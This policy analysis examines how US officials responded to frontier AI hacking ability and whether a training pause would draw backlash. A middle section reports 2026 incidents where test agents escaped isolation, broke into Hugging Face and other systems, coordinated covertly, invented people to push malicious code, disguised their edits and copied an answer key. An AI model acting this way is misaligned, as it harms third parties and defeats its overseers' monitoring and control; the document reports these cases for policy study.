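A training pause would make most sense if defenders were falling behind on repairs that existing models had already shown to be necessary. The evidence is mixed. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker can try something and abandon it if it fails, but a hospital can't let a program rewrite its systems to see what breaks. Yet Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers had issued patches at record rates, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC responded to the December result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which it addressed to organisations that need to defend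 themselves.

### Weaknesses to repair and weaknesses to exploit

Governments have renounced biological weapons, but they routinely hack one another. A flaw in widely used software endangers the power companies that run it, but an intelligence agency can exploit the same flaw against its targets. The United States already handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the manufacturer about a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret for the government's use.

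That procedure deals with flaws one at a time. A frontier model can find many with little effort, and a pause raises the same conflict about the model itself. The Department of Homeland Security would want civilian operators to repair the flaws the model finds, while the NSA's hackers would want to exploit them first. Either might resent a halt in training. Both could accept a release limited to the government and trusted defenders, because they would keep access to the model while criminals and foreign intelligence services would have none.

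They would still disagree about what to do with the flaws. If rivals are only months behind, their models will soon find many of the same weaknesses. A secret flaw then loses its value faster and becomes more dangerous to leave open, which strengthens the case for repairing it. But an agency that expects its secret flaws to lose their value soon also has a reason to use them quickly, and it would not welcome a pause that denied it the best tool for finding new ones.

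Biological findings rarely produce this split. No American agency has a lawful use for a model that helps amateurs make pathogens, so a developer that stopped over such a finding would mainly have to justify delaying medical advances and the model's other uses. But a developer that stopped because its model was too good at hacking would be withholding a capability that part of its government wants.

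### Removing the dangerous material

To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability without stopping work. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

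Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. One likely reason is that hacking skill doesn't come mainly from texts about hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyber ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A developer that removes manuals on breaking into networks must still leave in the understanding of software that makes the model worth buying.

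Under the gain-and-loss rule, this alternative loses almost no time (t is close to zero), so even a small reduction in risk could justify it. But the reduction may not last, because Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and anyone with the missing material can now try to train the model on it. AISI's result for protein models shows why that is a concern, although those are a different kind of system. A foreign intelligence service would have both the material and the skill, so removing the material mostly hinders less capable attackers. It also takes some help away from defenders, who need to understand attacks to stop them.

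Data removal looks more promising in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is narrower and more of it may depend on specialised texts. Officials who accept this argument have less reason to support a pause because of biological uplift, provided the developer keeps control of the weights. Judging by Moonshot's numbers, officials who want to keep hacking ability from attackers will probably still have to restrict who gets the model.

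## The 2026 incidents in which models left their test environments

In July and August 2026, several hacking tests affected real computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published an account of what went wrong in its own tests, and a security firm reported a fourth case involving a Chinese model. Officials who had been reading scores from simulated networks now also had reports of incidents that affected real companies.

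### Four disclosures in just over two weeks

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and that it did not know whose agent it was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring, brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement.

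Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. It had also made them less likely to refuse than usual, so that it could see how much they could do. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the problems. They obtained a limited amount of private data and some internal credentials, and used accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers.

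OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents were taking credentials from Hugging Face by 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident publicly. An OpenAI team had also seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant what that team had seen was.

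The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, from three separate incidents, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were solving capture-the-flag challenges and had been told they had no internet access. A setup error by Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of data in a company's database. Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful program online that ran on 15 real systems and exposed a security company's credentials. A research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incident was in April, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic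 had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

AISI's case differs because the institute had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had asked seven models to solve a challenge on a simulated network in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

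WIRED reported the fourth case on 6 August. Frontier Security, an American firm, was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 with free sandbox software from AISI. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model went online and copied the answer key from GitHub instead of solving the problem it had been set. The model attacked nobody, but Insurance Journal (2026) quotes Frontier's complaint that a publicly available model has no guardrails against such behaviour.

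Anthropic's and AISI's rates are not directly comparable because they counted different things. Anthropic counted break-ins and found about one in 23,500 runs, while AISI counted any serious action outside the task and found nine in 43 runs for Mythos 5 alone. Most of Anthropic's runs also gave the model no reason to go looking online. Still, the gap suggests that a model's behaviour depends heavily on how testers set up the task.

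### Loss of control or a badly run test?

The main evidence for early loss of control is the OpenAI incident, because the models there overcame real isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. They were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and began dividing up the work. No human had told them to attack Hugging Face, and some refused to take part. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm outside infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued.

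The AISI incident also involved deception. The agent invented people without being prompted to, and when someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute had misconfigured some tasks so that they seemed impossible to solve by the intended route, which may have pushed the agents towards stranger methods. But in other runs, an agent misbehaved even though it had all the instructions it needed.

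Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

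Anthropic makes the best case for the other reading. It describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. Its models had been told to break into something and falsely assured that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. They used basic techniques, and Anthropic saw no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

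Much of the OpenAI incident fits this reading too. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to the test. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. It also calculated that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), security specialists said that agents had left their test environments before, but that it was surprising how poorly the laboratories had been watching them.

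Leah Siskind, a former deputy director of the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, makes the political version of this argument in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026). She points out that people lowered the safety limits, designed the test environment, and gave the agents the tool that let them out. She wants stronger federal oversight and criticizes companies that call for a global pause while "pressing down on the gas". The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That is hard to believe of the OpenAI case, since the victim reported the break-in before anyone knew who was behind it.

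Loss of control means that an AI acts outside human direction and people cannot readily reverse it. The agents in the OpenAI and AISI incidents met the first condition, but none of the four cases met the second. OpenAI and AISI stopped their agents once they noticed them, Anthropic found its break-ins in the records of past runs, and Kimi K3 only copied an answer key. So "early evidence" seems fair for the OpenAI and AISI incidents, while Anthropic's three and Kimi K3's are mostly about weak isolation. Still, testers will keep making mistakes, and a model that behaves well only when every test is set up perfectly is not very reassuring.

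What a developer should stop depends on what caused the incidents. If the problem is weak isolation, the developer can halt the tests and fix them, as Anthropic did with its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. But OpenAI traced the agents' first unauthorised message to a training run in May, and found that cheating and illicit communication increased during training that contributed to the model. These findings are a reason to halt training, and OpenAI did pause some of it.

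### What officials asked for

One group of officials asked for a halt, and it was a narrow one.

| Who | Date (2026) | Main request | A halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives Ogles and Ramirez | 31 July | A briefing from OpenAI | No |
| 15 Republican state attorneys general | 3 August | Preserve all records; protect whistleblowers | Yes, of one type of hacking test |
| 29 House Democrats | 10 August | Logs, hearings, an investigation and federal guardrails | No, though they asked about paused training |
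| Alabama's attorney general | 24 August | Documents, under subpoena | No new request |
| White House | From 23 July | Nothing in public | No |

Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), they worried that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI had failed to notice in real time. But they also worried that guardrails can stop defenders from using a model to investigate an attack. Hugging Face had done its forensic work with open-source models, and one news story they cited said the affair had "Made Chinese AI the Hero".

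The 15 Republican attorneys general went further in their letter to OpenAI, telling it to "cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it shows that it can run them in a controlled way (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). This temporary halt on safety grounds would not have affected training, so it falls well short of a pause on frontier models. It would also have cut off the kind of evidence governments can use to judge how dangerous a model is.

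The House Democrats called the breach a matter of national security. Their letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) contains 23 questions. They asked whether OpenAI had paused training on all its models or only on the prototype, and on what basis it had judged it safe to resume. They also asked whether the company would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself before it had guardrails in place. These questions suggest that the members did not think a pause would give China an advantage.

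In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall said that states should balance America's global competitiveness against protecting consumers. But neither he nor the officials who wrote the three letters complained that OpenAI's response to the breach was slowing the country down. This is only mild evidence against the backlash argument, because these officials were writing to a company they blamed for a break-in, and none of them buys AI for the government.

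The White House said much less. An official said Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Trump said he was looking at controls. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, criticized this limited response, according to The Jerusalem Post. Bannon cited the threat to national security and asked for at least a "rudimentary framework" of regulation.

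A draft framework for testing models already existed before the incidents. In June, the administration had said it would ask developers to submit models with advanced hacking skills for voluntary testing. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes the framework as secret. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials showed companies the final text at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone photograph it, and it contained no process for reporting incidents publicly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that executives heard reviewers would check whether new models could help to make biological weapons or break into classified systems or nuclear communications. The framework exempts open models.

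That kind of review would have missed two of the summer's cases, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that drove the Hugging Face breach, and Kimi K3 is an open model. The White House may have privately asked companies for more, perhaps even delays, but it told Semafor it did not plan to publish the details.

### Why a break-in is easier to act on than a score

When a developer reports an alarming test score, an official has to decide whether the test is meaningful, whether the company is exaggerating and whose job it is to respond. The Harris brothers met officials who were stuck on that last question for years. The Hugging Face breach raised few of these difficulties at first, because Hugging Face reported it as an intrusion by an unknown party. The FBI routinely investigates intrusions, so it did not need a theory of AI risk, a new law or OpenAI's permission to begin.

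Hugging Face, the victim, had its own evidence. It logged more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and the attorneys general used its account to argue that OpenAI had been slow to notice. By contrast, nobody outside a laboratory can check a model's test score unless the developer provides the model. Officials who distrust companies' claims about their own products may care more about having a second set of records than about how severe the harm was.

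The legal authority is better suited to investigating than to punishing. Federal computer-crime law mainly targets people who break into systems intentionally, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. This may be why the states turned to consumer-protection law. An intrusion case also doesn't lead naturally to a pause, because investigators collect evidence, victims repair their systems and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, but none of them ordinarily tells a company to stop training a model.

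The same logs may interest the NSA's hackers. People familiar with the breach told Bloomberg that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

The advantages of an ordinary intrusion also disappear if the victim doesn't notice it. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, so they could not have called the FBI. Officials learned of those incidents only because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. If such disclosures mainly lead to subpoenas, other developers will have less reason to look for incidents of their own.

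## What the US executive branch did in 2026

The White House said little in public about the summer's break-ins, but it had already restricted two companies' models in June. The restrictions are better evidence of concern than a statement would be, because customers had to do without the models for a while.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the June measures together created such a system, though no single step did so. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published on the legal website Lawfare, reported that the administration still had not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

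### Thirty days for the government

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives. One of the two notable changes shortened the government's early access to new models. The May draft gave it up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order settled on 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. An administration that mainly wanted to delay new models would have had little reason to cut the period by two-thirds.

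*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, then work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive it next. The order doesn't specify how long those partners should have the model before the public does, so the total delay could exceed 30 days.

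The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explains in its summary of the order that the security reason is the models' hacking ability. Other, defensive parts of the order direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and create a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The early access is best understood as a way to give defenders a head start.

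The order doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. Its text alone would not cover a model that gave strong help with biological weapons but was poor at hacking. The unpublished framework may be broader, since executives reportedly heard that reviewers would also check for help with biological weapons.

The order does not call for developers to stop training, and a company can work on its next model while officials examine the current one. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, a journal of national security law, argues that the order could not lawfully have authorised it, because it invokes no statute that would allow it. But the statement applies only to one section of the order and doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

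### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On 12 June the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because a company that sells over the internet can't easily tell which of its users are foreign. The models returned on 1 July.

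The White House reportedly feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. That doesn't imply that Anthropic should never have built such a capable model. Officials who wanted less capable models would be unlikely to let these two return after 18 days.

The gain-and-loss rule gives a rough idea of how worried officials needed to be for the ban to make sense. Eighteen days is about 0.6 months, so if rivals could exploit half of that, the country lost the equivalent of 0.3 months of lead. If the feared harm was as bad as losing 100 months of lead, the ban was worthwhile as long as it lowered the probability of that harm by more than 0.3 percentage points. The actual loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic was free to keep training new models. The ban therefore shows that officials saw a real danger, but not that they thought it was large.

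Officials may also have acted in haste, which would make the restrictions weaker evidence of what their agencies want. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, called the restrictions an overreaction to predictable concerns. He argued that officials lacked the experts they now needed because they had earlier dismissed the risks. He said the result was an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve, in remarks that PYMNTS, a business news site, quoted from Politico.

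### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to give everyone access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company wrote that it was doing so at the government's request, and Sam Altman introduced the change with "Bad news". Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the administration was approving access customer by customer because of security concerns. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that OpenAI had permission for a broad launch.

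"Security concerns" is a vaguer reason than the one given for the Anthropic ban. The request was formally voluntary, but Conner argues that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. He also describes hostility between the administration and Anthropic, which means the export controls may have been partly a punishment. But that hostility can't explain why officials then restricted Anthropic's main competitor, so a security motive is more plausible for the two measures together.

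Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, made the most direct objection in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It warned that the limits threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory in developing and selling competing models. This is the usual argument against a safety pause, except that here the government was causing the delay. Officials evidently thought a short delay was worth the risk.

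In June, the government held models back and at least one of the companies wanted to release its model sooner, the reverse of the roles described in the backlash argument.

### Who gets to see the models

The NSA has a central role in the new testing programme, and early access to models helps it with both spying and defence. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

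The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has also described frontier models as a danger. Two days after Trump signed the order, he said he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, citing Anthropic's Mythos as an example. He said companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He did not call for a pause. Describing models as weapons can support arguments for or against one, because the Pentagon worries about weapons that others hold but also buys weapons for itself.

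In September the White House reportedly went further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to temporarily withhold models from British testers. It wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by 10 November, so the hold either ended within weeks or did not cover that model.

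This request is the clearest sign that officials care about who receives a model first. Britain is a close ally, and its testers have produced some of the best public evidence about models' hacking ability. Keeping models from them may protect American networks for a few weeks, but it postpones an independent check on whether the models are safe. It could also hinder an American developer that wanted outside confirmation of an alarming test result.

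### Asking to slow down

On 28 July, while the government was deciding who could use finished models, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

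As Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the letter's signatories wanted the option to slow development in case the technology advanced faster than the people building it could handle, but they didn't ask anyone to pause or slow down at that point. An official could support that option without accepting any immediate delay, and its international scope would answer the objection that China would keep going. In September, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The agreement is related to the letter's request, but it doesn't create a mechanism for slowing development, and AP's account doesn't connect it to the letter.

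In September, Amodei went further and called for a coordinated slowdown. He warned that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, and he wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement, according to Garekar.

Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and told conspiracy theorists, traitors and leakers to beware. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reported that he also mocked Amodei by name as "a perfect little angel".

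These attacks partly support the backlash argument, since a chief executive who reads them could reasonably expect the president to treat caution as disloyalty. But Trump was attacking a request for rules and a coordinated slowdown, and none of the companies involved had stopped work in the way Amodei proposed. In the same posts, he wrote that his administration had already stopped AI "people" like Amodei from doing bad things, and that it had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over the companies. He evidently thought these claims were consistent with rejecting the developers' proposal to slow down together.

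David Sacks, who was no longer the AI czar, distinguished a company's own caution from a request for rules. He told developers that if their unreleased models were scary enough, "I support your decision to be responsible." He added that they had a selfish reason to slow down, because they could face enormous liability if a product enabled a damaging cyberattack. He thus endorsed a pause by a single company, though he did not believe the company's motives were purely altruistic.

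### OpenAI's two pauses

The government had two actual pauses to react to, both by OpenAI. The company announced the first on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs had to wait until they met new security rules.

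OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level of hacking ability. The pause therefore reflected concerns about both loss of control and misuse. OpenAI wrote that it brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

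Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So a competitor was continuing, as the backlash argument assumes, but that competitor was American.

OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. Some agents had found developer keys for Education Department data, though they gathered only public information. Others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere online, which nobody had told them to do. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses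 training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September and linked it to another incident, in which a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Officials had several chances to show displeasure, or approval, in the weeks around it:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models |
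| 24 September | Altman attends the White House state dinner for Xi |
| 25 September | OpenAI makes the pause public |
| 26 September | The SEC and the Education Department comment on the website incidents |
| 27 September | Amodei dines with Trump at the White House |
| 28 September | OpenAI delays the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has lunch with Trump and signs an accord with him |
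| 1 October | OpenAI's pause ends |
| 23 October | OpenAI says publicly that it has resumed training |

The South Korean report *트럼프, AI 수장들과 회동* (iNews24, 2026) covers both dinners. Amodei was invited less than two weeks after Trump mocked him online, and both companies reached the president despite his hostility.

OpenAI separately delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a model close to release. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI went to the White House lunch with training halted and a release postponed.

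Trump said after the lunch that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The accord commits companies to strong internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the results. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it allows that some of the steps might later become law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). None of these oversight measures requires a company to pause. On the same day, Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology, AP reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

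A developer could take the praise for self-policing as permission to stop on its own. But Trump didn't mention OpenAI's pause in the remarks AP quoted, and he had recently said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

### What the agencies didn't say

The agencies said less than the president. The agents had probed the websites of the SEC and the Education Department, among others. The SEC said that the agents had accessed no nonpublic information, and the Education Department said it had found no effect on its website or databases. Both were commenting on the incidents, and neither thanked OpenAI for pausing or complained about the pause. Axios's account of the August pause quotes outside experts but no officials.

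None of this coverage mentions OpenAI losing or gaining a contract because of a pause. The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk doesn't show how a pause affects contracts either, because that dispute began over military uses that Anthropic refused to allow, not over a safety pause.

Officials' silence is weak evidence in either direction. Agencies often take months to choose a supplier, seldom explain the choice in public and keep some contracts secret. OpenAI's wording also suggests that its first pause was already over when the company announced it, and the second lasted only 11 days, so a purchasing office might not have noticed either one. The silence counts against the version of the backlash argument in which officials rush to condemn any company that pauses, but it is very little evidence of whether a buyer would quietly choose another supplier after a six-month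 pause.

Incidents may also threaten companies' federal business. In August, Tucker reported that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts coming while they worked with the White House on safety measures. If the companies feared losing contracts because of rogue agents, a pause could delay sales but also protect them by preventing another incident.

OpenAI resumed training after tightening its security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the same announcement, the company disclosed a flaw in widely used software. Civilian cyber defenders can use such information, whatever they think of the halt.

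### The Pentagon's case for speed

The official statement most at odds with welcoming a pause is the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January. It says the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully behave as its makers intend. A developer that pauses because its model is misaligned makes the opposite judgement.

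The strategy also calls for the newest models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, and makes a supplier's ability to deliver them a primary criterion for future purchases. The 30 days start at public release, so a developer that pauses before releasing a model doesn't miss the deadline. But a military buyer that wants the newest model will look at what other suppliers have just released.

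The strategy is mainly about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, and it doesn't set a pace for companies training new models. It also came out in January, before Mythos, the June restrictions and the Hugging Face breach. For both reasons, it shouldn't be read as the government's answer to a safety pause. Michael's June warning about cyber weapons shows that at least one senior Pentagon official was also worried about what companies were releasing. He didn't withdraw the strategy's judgement about speed, but the two positions are compatible, because a military planner can want an imperfect model in American hands quickly and still want the company to keep it from everyone else.

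### Less capability or more control?

The NSA decides which models need special handling, and it is part of the Defense Department, which ranks speed above alignment. This arrangement makes more sense if the special handling is meant to let the government use and examine powerful models before others can, rather than to hold back AI.

The rest of the record fits that explanation. In the June order, the government promises to "cultivate" advanced capabilities while giving officials early access to them. The two June restrictions lasted 18 and 12 days, and the public then got the models. The reported request about British testers would have put American systems first in line. The government did not publicly ask a developer to stop training or to make a model less capable in any of these cases. It might have done so privately, since the framework is secret, but an agency that wants access to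 all models is unlikely to ask for fewer of them.

Controlling access can still be a genuine security aim, since it gives defenders time to patch their systems. If a developer withheld a finished model for safety reasons and offered it to government testers, it would be doing roughly what the administration asked of OpenAI in June. Officials have a clear reason to accept that.

A training pause offers officials less. It may prevent a dangerous model from escaping or causing damage during development, but it also delays the next model the NSA would like to see. As far as is known, officials neither punished nor thanked OpenAI for its two training pauses. The pauses were short, and OpenAI promised to resume once it had better safeguards, so officials never had to decide how long they were willing to wait.

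## What members of Congress have proposed

Some members of Congress want to go much further than the agencies, which have not publicly asked any developer to stop training. Members' proposals range from studying advanced AI to banning the most advanced kinds, but only a study has become law. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

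### A committee to study AGI

In December 2025 Trump signed the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which had passed with votes from both parties. One section required the Defense Secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must forecast how AI could progress towards AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and draw up a policy for adopting and controlling systems more advanced than today's. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

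The committee covers the department's own use of AI and can't delay a company's model. It could as easily recommend buying an AGI quickly as handling one cautiously. But it makes two senior officials responsible for a subject that few had treated as their job.

### Two races in one hearing

On 25 June 2025, Mark Beall, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party at *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing on why American AI must lead. He said the United States was in two races. The first was with China for economic and military advantage, which he wanted to win through deregulation and faster adoption. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they build.

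Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization, but he didn't ask for a pause. He also wanted a "narrow dialogue" with China about reducing the danger if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Four months later he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

Members who raise the prospect of superintelligence at hearings disagree about how to respond, and some may want to reach it sooner. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until we know it is safe. He announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He argued that the first country to reach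 superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century.

The question most relevant to a pause came from Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, who thought safety and speed were in conflict and asked how far getting safety right would hurt the country's chances of winning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that he saw no trade-off so far. He said seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars, and safer AI would attract customers too. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, answered "Absolutely" when asked whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed.

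Clark's answer works for safety features but less well for a halt, because a carmaker that stops production to fix its brakes has nothing to sell in the meantime, even if customers will like the brakes later.

### Tests without a pass mark

Three months after the hearing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a testing programme close to the one Beall had requested. They introduced it as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Hawley named national security among his reasons, alongside civil liberties and protections for workers, in his office's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

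The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, would have to set up a programme of classified tests within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

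The tests have no pass mark, and a developer complies by taking part and supplying what officials ask for. It could therefore receive an alarming report and still release the model immediately. The bill also restricts only "deployment", which means giving people outside the company access, so a company could keep training a model and using it internally throughout.

The duty to take part starts earlier, when a company takes steps to begin a training run. If OpenAI's prototype was large enough to qualify, officials could have demanded to test it before it broke into Hugging Face. Such testing could also help a developer that pauses, because government experts could confirm the finding that led it to pause. The bill neither rewards nor penalises a company for choosing to pause.

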